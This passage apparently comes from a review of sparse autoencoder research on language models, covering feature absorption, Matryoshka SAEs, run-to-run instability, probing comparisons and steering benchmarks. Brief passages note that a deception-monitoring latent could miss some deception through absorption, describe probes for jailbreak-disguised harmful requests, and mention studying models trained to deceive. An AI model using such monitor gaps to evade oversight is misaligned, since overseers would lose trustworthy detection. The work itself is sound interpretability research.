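An SAE can also merge unrelated features, which Bussmann and colleagues call feature composition. Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes, each with its own direction. A dictionary of 20 latents could represent a red triangle with two active latents, "red" and "triangle". A dictionary of 100 latents could represent each combination with a single active latent. If the two directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so merging them lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. The merged dictionary therefore has a lower loss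 even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

### Absorption and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a less visible problem while studying how well latents track the first letter of a word. Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts ending with a phrase such as "dog has the first letter:", recorded the activation at the word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. For each probe, they then looked for the latent with the closest encoder direction.

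Most letters had one or two latents that stood out, but these latents did not classify words as well as the probes in any SAE. In very sparse SAEs, a letter's latent was usually right when it was active but missed many words. In less sparse SAEs, it missed fewer words but was also active on wrong words.

Latent 6510 in a layer-3 SAE seems to respond to tokens that start with S. It is active on most of them, but not on "short". The probe detects the S in "short", and the model can spell the word, so the information is in the activation. Latent 1085 is active on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its decoder direction has a component along the probe's direction about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

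To check that the model uses this component, the researchers switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption. The specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature, and the general latent misses some of the cases it should cover.

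The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such gaps. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Every activation that contains $t$ also contains $s$, because "short" always starts with S. An ordinary S-word such as "snake" gives the activation $s$ (leaving out its other features), while "short" gives $s + t$. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

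| Dictionary | Latent 1 reads / writes | Latent 2 reads / writes | Values on "snake" | Values on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $s$ / $s$ | $t$ / $t$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | $s - t$ / $s$ | $t$ / $s + t$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 subtracts $t$ from what it reads, so its value on "short" is $1 - 1 = 0$. Latent 2 compensates by writing both $s$ and $t$, so the reconstruction is the same with only one latent active.

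Chanin and colleagues turned this into a short proof. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), so that latent 1 reads $s - \delta t$ and latent 2 writes $t + \delta s$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the average sum of the two latent values is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the L1 penalty pushes towards complete absorption. If the general feature is present in 25% of activations and the specific one in 5%, the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

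The proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions. Many SAEs set it to 1, so latent 2 must take the value $\sqrt{2}$ on "short" to reconstruct $s + t$. The penalty for that word still falls, from 2 to 1.41. It is enough that one feature never occurs without another. Superposition is not needed, since the feature directions in this example are orthogonal.

An experiment on artificial data was consistent with the proof. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but absorption occurred when one feature (the specific one) could appear only together with another (the general one). When the strength of the general feature varied, absorption was usually partial. On typical inputs that contained both features, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22, and it fell to zero when the general feature was weaker than usual.

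### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's latents. They counted a case as absorption if a different latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction partly matched the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

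Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. They expect their metric to understate the problem, since it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent is only weakened. The metric also relies on thresholds they chose by inspecting examples. It does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token.

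The Arabic-script latent's failure to fire on the prefix "al-" looks similar, although nobody has shown that absorption caused it. The letter experiments make it hard to treat a latent's inactivity as evidence that the information is missing from the activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same conclusion from splitting and absorption. A safety team that monitors a latent for deception, for example, could miss a particular form of deception because a more specific latent fires instead.

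### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues took absorption as a flaw in the training objective and changed the objective. Their Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest uses only the first $m_1$ latents, the next uses the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each one must reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it:

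$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, and $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss that OpenAI introduced to revive dead latents.

This discourages absorption, as the word "short" illustrates. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is $\|s + t\|^2 = 2$. If that latent is active, only $t$ is missing and the error is 1. In a version with an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption would reduce the penalty by at most 0.1 but increase this error by 1. Training therefore favors early latents that cover their whole category, and later latents can add detail.

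The researchers trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes that started at 2,048. They compared them with several other kinds of SAE, among them BatchTopK, the rule their own SAEs use to choose the active latents. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
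| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts. When the researchers switched off the latents for one class of text, a classifier for that class lost accuracy, while classifiers for other classes changed less than they did with ordinary SAEs. Automatic descriptions predicted the activity of Matryoshka latents about as well as that of BatchTopK latents. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

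In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for both names, as well as a general latent for female words that was still active on both.

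The drawbacks are modest. Reconstruction is slightly worse, as one would expect when the SAE can no longer save latents through absorption, and training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions about as well as other SAEs' reconstructions did. Most of the evidence is quantitative, and Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that it may not show how useful the latents are to people studying them.

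Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption without eliminating it. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it further by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text at random with "..." before running the language model. This breaks up some of the regular combinations that encourage absorption. On a score where 100 means no absorption, masking raised a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents. With 80 or 160 active latents, the scores were already near 99, and masking lowered them slightly.

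### Stitching dictionaries and decomposing latents

The nested design lets one SAE describe activations at several levels of detail, but the researcher still chooses the dictionary sizes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) tested whether SAEs can find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be broken down further.

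They tested completeness by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents, called "novel", improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added because they contain information it lacks. Others, which Leask and colleagues call "reconstruction" latents, behave much like latents the smaller SAE already has and can replace them. Bussmann and colleagues reported that only about a third of the latents in an SAE of twice the size were novel, and that the rest covered concepts similar to those of the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

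To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work that decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Latents of a large SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one.

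These results are strong evidence that none of the tested dictionaries is a complete list of the model's features, but they do not rule out that such a list exists and SAEs fail to find it. The model also may not build the Einstein direction from the parts a meta-SAE finds, because that decomposition may reflect the meta-SAE's own sparsity objective. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs may still be useful, and advise researchers either to look for canonical units with other methods or to choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

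### Two runs on the same data

Even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations, can learn different latents. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Delisle and Tan report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that the runs on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. At similar sparsity, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested objective in Matryoshka training keeps the early latents general but does not ensure that the same latents recur across runs or sparsity levels.

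A figure like 30% depends on what counts as a match. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if the other SAE has a decoder direction within about 45 degrees of the latent's own (a cosine of at least 0.7). Bricken and colleagues had compared the latents' activations instead, so the agreement they found between two one-layer models does not contradict the low percentages for larger models.

Other work suggests that training runs agree more than a comparison of single latents implies. Delisle and Tan summarise a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual latents often don't recur across runs, but the subspaces they span largely do. A subspace is the set of all activations formed by adding multiples of a group of directions. The study also found that the stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

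Two training runs can find the same subspace but different latents. If activations fill a plane evenly in all directions, four latents that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point exactly. The same four latents rotated by any angle can too, with the same loss. If the rotation is 45 degrees, the closest match between the two sets has a cosine of about 0.71. In a four-dimensional subspace, the closest match can be as low as 0.5, well below the usual cut-off, even though both sets describe the same activations. If many latents come from such subspaces, researchers should compare groups of latents across runs and be careful about interpreting one latent by itself.

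### One dominant direction

Delisle and Tan found another source of instability, which affects the latents researchers are most likely to study. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For most models, they trained three to five SAEs from different random starts. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with 64 latents active per token. They ranked the latents by importance, measured by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each latent to zero in the reconstruction.

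In seven of the ten models, the 50 most important latents recurred across training runs less often than latents in general. In GPT-2, for example, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. This is surprising, because the model and the data should determine important latents more firmly than others.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that some models produce at a few coordinates and a few token positions, often the first token. They are connected with attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. These values are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle-layer activations of the ten models.

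An SAE could represent the dominant direction $v$ with one latent, but it can also combine several latents that each point partly along $v$. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to $v$ and the two latent directions

$$d_{+} = 0.5\,v + 0.866\,u, \qquad d_{-} = 0.5\,v - 0.866\,u$$

If the activation is $10v$ and both latents have the value 10, the $u$ parts cancel and the reconstruction is exact. Another run may use a different direction $u'$ instead of $u$, in which case the cosine similarity between the two runs' latents is only 0.25. Both solutions satisfy TopK equally well, because it limits the number of active latents but not their values.

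The example also shows why such latents look important. Switching off $d_{-}$ leaves $5v + 8.66u$, and the large $u$ component was never in the activation. Most of the damage to the model's predictions should come from this component rather than from the loss of $v$. Delisle and Tan confirmed this by removing only the part of each top latent that is perpendicular to $v$. In four of the models, this did 88–100% as much damage as switching off the whole latent.

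In practice, dozens of latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, share this function. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use, and almost none of them recurred in another run. Across the whole dictionary, however, more important latents were slightly more likely to recur, and the pattern reversed only among the top-ranked latents. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Gerasimov and colleagues.

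An L1 penalty should discourage tiles, since the two latent values in the example add up to 20, while a single latent along $v$ would need only 10. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty did not have the problem in any of the models tested. Dropping the penalty in 2024 had removed shrinkage, but it apparently also made different runs less likely to learn the same latents.

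### Results after removing the direction

The proposed remedy keeps the TopK rule. Delisle and Tan computed the dominant direction, subtracted each activation's component along it, and trained the SAE on the remainder. They added the component back to the reconstruction before passing the result to the language model. The table gives the percentage of latents that recurred in another run, before and after this change.

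| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Top 50 latents, before → after | All latents, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 → 73.0 | 46.6 → 44.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6.0 → 92.0 | 62.9 → 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6.0 → 99.5 | 47.8 → 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 39.5 → 94.5 | 66.2 → 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 87.0 → 93.5 | 58.1 → 62.1 |

Where the direction was less dominant, as in Gemma, the most important latents were already stable. Excluding latents that point partly along the dominant direction from the ranking worked about as well as retraining, so users of an existing SAE can correct for the problem without retraining it. In GPT-2, just ignoring the first token of each text when ranking the latents was enough, raising the share from 5.5% to 70%.

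The size of the effect also depends on how one measures importance. Setting a latent to zero is an unnatural change, particularly if other latents cancel part of its effect. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's active values with other values it normally takes, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred without any correction, but still only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

The corrected rankings were somewhat more useful for editing behaviour. The researchers chose five of the top 50 latents and tried to switch the model's verb from "is" to "are", or the reverse, by copying the latents' values from a sentence with a different subject. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they left out the latents along the dominant direction, it worked in 9% of cases in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. In Pythia-160M, it failed with every ranking.

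### What variance explained can hide

The dominant direction also distorts variance explained, the most common measure of an SAE's fit. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along that direction, and let $U$ be the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. The total is a weighted average of the part along the direction and the rest:

$$U_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1 U_1 + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

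SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero and

$$U_{\mathrm{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\mathrm{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

If 97% of the variance lies along the dominant direction and an SAE leaves 1% of the total unexplained, it fails to explain $0.01 / 0.03$, or about 33%, of the variance outside that direction. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but still left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Training without the dominant direction reduced that figure to 22%, and replacing activations with reconstructions then increased the language model's loss 44% less than before. In the other models, the remaining error fell by at most 5%.

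This matters more for some public SAEs than for others, depending on how their makers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was 2–5% higher than the reported error. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the reported error. For Qwen-Scope, it was about 99 times the reported error on unfiltered activations. The two were nearly equal once Delisle and Tan left out the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme length, which the Qwen team had also excluded from training.

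### Consistency as a training goal

Removing the dominant direction stabilises the top of the ranking but has little effect on most of the dictionary. After removal, between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred in another run, depending on the model, and the share fell slightly in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. The dominant direction therefore cannot explain why the remaining latents lack a match. These SAEs were small and trained on 5 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, so the percentages may not apply to the large public collections.

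Song and colleagues have argued for making consistency across runs a goal of SAE training. The argument has some force, because researchers can only build on each other's descriptions of latents if the latents reappear. The L1 penalty shows that training can influence consistency, and experiments by Delisle and Tan on Pythia-1.4B give an idea of the price:

| Penalty weight | All latents that recur | L0 | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
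|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 64 | 22.8% |
| 0.3 | 71.8% | 63 | 22.8% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 62 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 50 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 8 | 53.5% |

A moderate penalty makes the runs agree more with almost no downside. With the strongest penalty, they agree about nearly everything but leave more than half of the remaining variation unexplained. Consistency is therefore a poor goal by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly note that a latent's recurrence doesn't show that its label is correct. Two runs with the same objective can absorb the same feature in the same way.

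### Features that are not single directions

All of these comparisons assume that a feature is one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues challenged this assumption in a 2025 conference paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The standard counterexamples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which form cycles. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) cite them as cases where the overlap between directions reflects a real relationship between concepts, not just limited space.

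In an idealised version, the seven days are evenly spaced points on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. The feature is the position on the circle, which takes two numbers to describe. An SAE with one latent per day would reconstruct the points perfectly, and each latent would be easy to name. But the order of the days would appear only in the angles between the latents' directions. Monday's direction would have a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's.

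This overlap need not cause errors. Costa and Tolooshams measure the interference between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

which multiplies the overlap of their decoder directions by the average product of their values. If a token activates only one day's latent, the product is always zero, and so is the interference. Looking only at the directions, one might take the overlapping latents for Monday and Tuesday as a flaw in the dictionary, although they would reflect how the model arranges the days.

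A quantity that varies continuously, such as the time of day, has no natural number of latents. Suppose the activations cover a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. With eight evenly spaced latents, the largest squared error is about 0.15, and with sixteen it is about 0.04. A larger dictionary always reconstructs the circle better by dividing it into smaller pieces, and two runs may well divide it in different places. This would look like feature splitting and instability, even though the model has only one feature.

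The same can happen with more complicated curved shapes (manifolds). In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues examined whether SAEs capture concepts that have such shapes. Delisle and Tan cite their work and that of Engels and colleagues for the view that some of a model's structure does not decompose well into sparse sums of directions. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. This would fit that view, but small dictionaries and short training could also explain it.

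If the view is right, researchers need to look for groups of latents or use methods that search directly for subspaces and curved shapes, several of which Lamsiyah and colleagues list. Researchers do not know how many of a language model's features have this form, and the days and months are unusually tidy examples.

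## 2025: Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary that misses some features, or that changes from one training run to the next, could still be useful. In 2025 several groups tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. Most tasks involved using the model's activations to detect a concept in a text, or steering the model towards a concept.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

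In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison for detection. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a tweet expresses happiness. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

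An ordinary linear probe takes in the whole activation, here at the last token of the text. The SAE version is called a sparse probe, and the researchers built it in four steps:

1. Run the training activations through the SAE's encoder.
2. For each latent, compute the difference between its average value on the "yes" texts and on the "no" texts.
3. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences (usually 16 or 128).
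4. Fit a linear classifier to the values of those latents.

If a few latents represented the concept, a probe limited to them would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would overstate how well the method works. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation data to choose the best of five standard kinds of probe for each dataset. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes as an extra option and checked whether the test score rose. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

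That is not very surprising, since plenty of clean data leaves little for the restriction to improve. The researchers expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor, so they created four difficult conditions:

- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2;
- unbalanced classes, with between 5% and 95% "yes" texts;
- wrong labels, with up to half of the labels flipped at random;
- test texts unlike the training texts, for instance in another language, or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

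In the first three conditions, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average, however severe the condition. On the eight datasets for the last condition, ordinary logistic regression handled the change better than the SAE probe.

One of the eight tasks is to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, 122774, had an AUC of 0.99, and its automatically generated description mentioned living rooms. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent is inactive on the French phrase. The description fitted the English examples but was too broad.

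The researchers also tried to improve the probes by having OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and then dropping the less relevant ones. On two datasets, this raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen because of the change.

### The effect of a stronger baseline

An Anthropic team led by Trenton Bricken had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, which helps when the evidence is in the middle. The baseline likewise used the highest value of each activation coordinate, but individual coordinates seldom mean anything by themselves, so their highest values make a poor input for a probe.

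Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to look at. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its score for the text is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

The direction $v$ does the job of an ordinary probe. The direction $q$ determines the weights $a_t$, which add up to 1, so the probe can concentrate on the few tokens that matter. The choice of baseline changed the result considerably:

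| SAE probe | Baselines | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or learned weights, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

In the second row, SAEs appear to be the best tool for about a fifth of the tasks, but more than half of that advantage arose because only the SAE probe used the whole text.

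Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. They combined latent values from several tokens, reduced each value to "on" or "off", and used all the latents instead of a small selection. Their baselines used only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried the on-or-off step and found no significant difference. The weaker baseline may well explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that both would need to use the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier before anyone could attribute all of it to the baseline.

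Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. Newer designs performed slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. In the post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team warned that reconstruction loss, which many of these designs had improved, may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

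### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope published a post about a similar test. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with wording designed to get around a model's refusals (jailbreaks).

Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, and turned some requests into harmless tasks that still contained the harmful words, such as counting the words in the text. A further 3,850 prompts from other collections tested the probes on unfamiliar data, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognise violent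 vocabulary or a particular jailbreak would do badly on these prompts.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent of the original SAEs could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to carry over to new data better than a direction fitted to the whole activation.

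Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The team suspected that the comparison had been unfair to the SAEs, because the original SAEs for the chat model had not been trained on real conversations and might have lacked latents for things that occur only there. They trained new SAEs from scratch on conversations and also continued training existing ones on them. Both approaches helped about equally, but the retrained SAEs closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Randomly resetting some latents, or adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data, made no significant difference.

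### Why a known concept favours the probe

A linear probe starts with an advantage over an SAE because it can use any direction in the activation space and is trained on the exact distinction it will be tested on. An SAE's latents have to work for every kind of text. The encoder computes them from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less because reconstruction is imperfect. Researchers hoped that the information would be easier to use as latents.

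Suppose an SAE has a latent for explosives that is active on both "How do I build a bomb?" and "Whom do I call about an unexploded bomb?", and only the first counts as harmful. A probe that uses just this latent has to treat the two requests alike. A linear probe with enough examples of both can look for a direction that separates them. But the latent may still correspond to a concept the model uses.

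Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a related objection in a discussion of the DeepMind post. He expected that even a perfect SAE that missed no concepts might not make sparse probes much better on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. He thought it would be fairer to let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of the latents. Using o1 to rank the descriptions came close to this and produced small gains.

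Another reader in the discussion with Marks imagined that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful" intent, which correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's "harmful" label. A latent for this concept would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, but it might predict the model's behaviour better. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict that behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

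A co-author of the post replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The reply is partly convincing, because the sparse probes used the same labels to choose and weight their latents, so the labels alone do not explain why they transferred worse. Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAEs might represent the concepts imprecisely or lack some of them, or the SAEs might have equally good latents for accidental patterns. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that anyone with labelled examples who wants a detector for harmful intent should start with a linear probe.

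### A change of priorities at Google DeepMind

The post also announced that the team was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. To explain the decision, Smith and colleagues cited the harmful-intent result, the study of 113 datasets, negative results on steering, and work by Eoin Farrell and colleagues, who had found SAEs less effective than other methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They thought no single failure proved much, but argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks on which SAEs clearly outperformed other methods.

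The team expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They advised researchers still working on SAEs to study known flaws such as feature absorption rather than try to improve reconstruction, and mentioned Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They planned to compare models before and after further training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

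Google DeepMind continued some work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Its authors included Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who had co-written the post. The team trained its chat SAEs as the post had advised, by continuing to train base-model SAEs on conversations.

It also addressed another problem raised in the post, latents that are active on a large share of all tokens and are often hard to interpret. An L0 penalty does not discourage them, because L0 is the sum over all latents of $p_i$, the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. Two latents with shares of 1% and 19% therefore receive the same penalty as two with 10% each. Smith and colleagues added a term based on $p_i^2$, which penalizes the uneven pair more because its sum of squares is 0.036, compared with 0.020 for the even pair. This largely eliminated the very common latents but made reconstruction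 slightly worse.

The team also recommended weighting automated interpretation scores by how often each latent is active. Without this weighting, an SAE could get a high average score from thousands of rare, easily described latents while a few frequently active, unintelligible ones did most of the reconstruction.

### Steering on AxBench

The negative results on steering came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for both detection and steering. It covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, the researchers sampled 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the methods that need labels got 144 examples per concept, half of which did not express the concept. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept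 cost under a cent.

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore cannot do well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions, and calculated the score on the other half.

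The table gives averages over the four layers for some of the methods. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses labelled examples to train a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
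| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means asking a language model to write an instruction that mentions the concept and putting it before the user's request. It was by far the best way to steer, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Among methods that add a fixed direction, using the difference between average activations with and without the concept beat the SAE at both detection and steering. The SAE steered better than the linear probe, although the probe was far better at detection, so a direction that separates two sets of texts well does not necessarily make the model write such texts.

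Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the original descriptions must have matched their latents poorly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Neuronpedia's descriptions often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A wrong description lowers the SAE's score more than those of the other methods, which learn the described concept from examples. The higher SAE score only matches that of a baseline that counts words in the text (0.914), so this detection test was fairly easy.

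### Choosing latents that affect the output

In a 2025 reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued that better detection did not bring better steering, which suggests that the usual way of choosing latents is wrong for steering. They proposed choosing latents by an output score, which uses a latent's effect on the model's output to estimate how well it will steer.

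Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combined this score with labelled data. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. On the *AxBench* steering test, the latents for several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but worse than prompting.

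Without the output score, steering was only modestly worse, so most of the improvement seems to have come from matching latents to labels. The sparsity of the SAE made little difference.

These results show that some latents steer much better than *AxBench* had suggested. The comparison with LoRA is loose, though, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from the original benchmark, which used different concepts and layers, and did not run it on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags may be easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them. Keeping the 50 best matches, rather than sampling 500 concepts, shows what an SAE can do for the concepts it captures well. Someone with a particular concept in mind also needs to know whether the SAE has a suitable latent for it.

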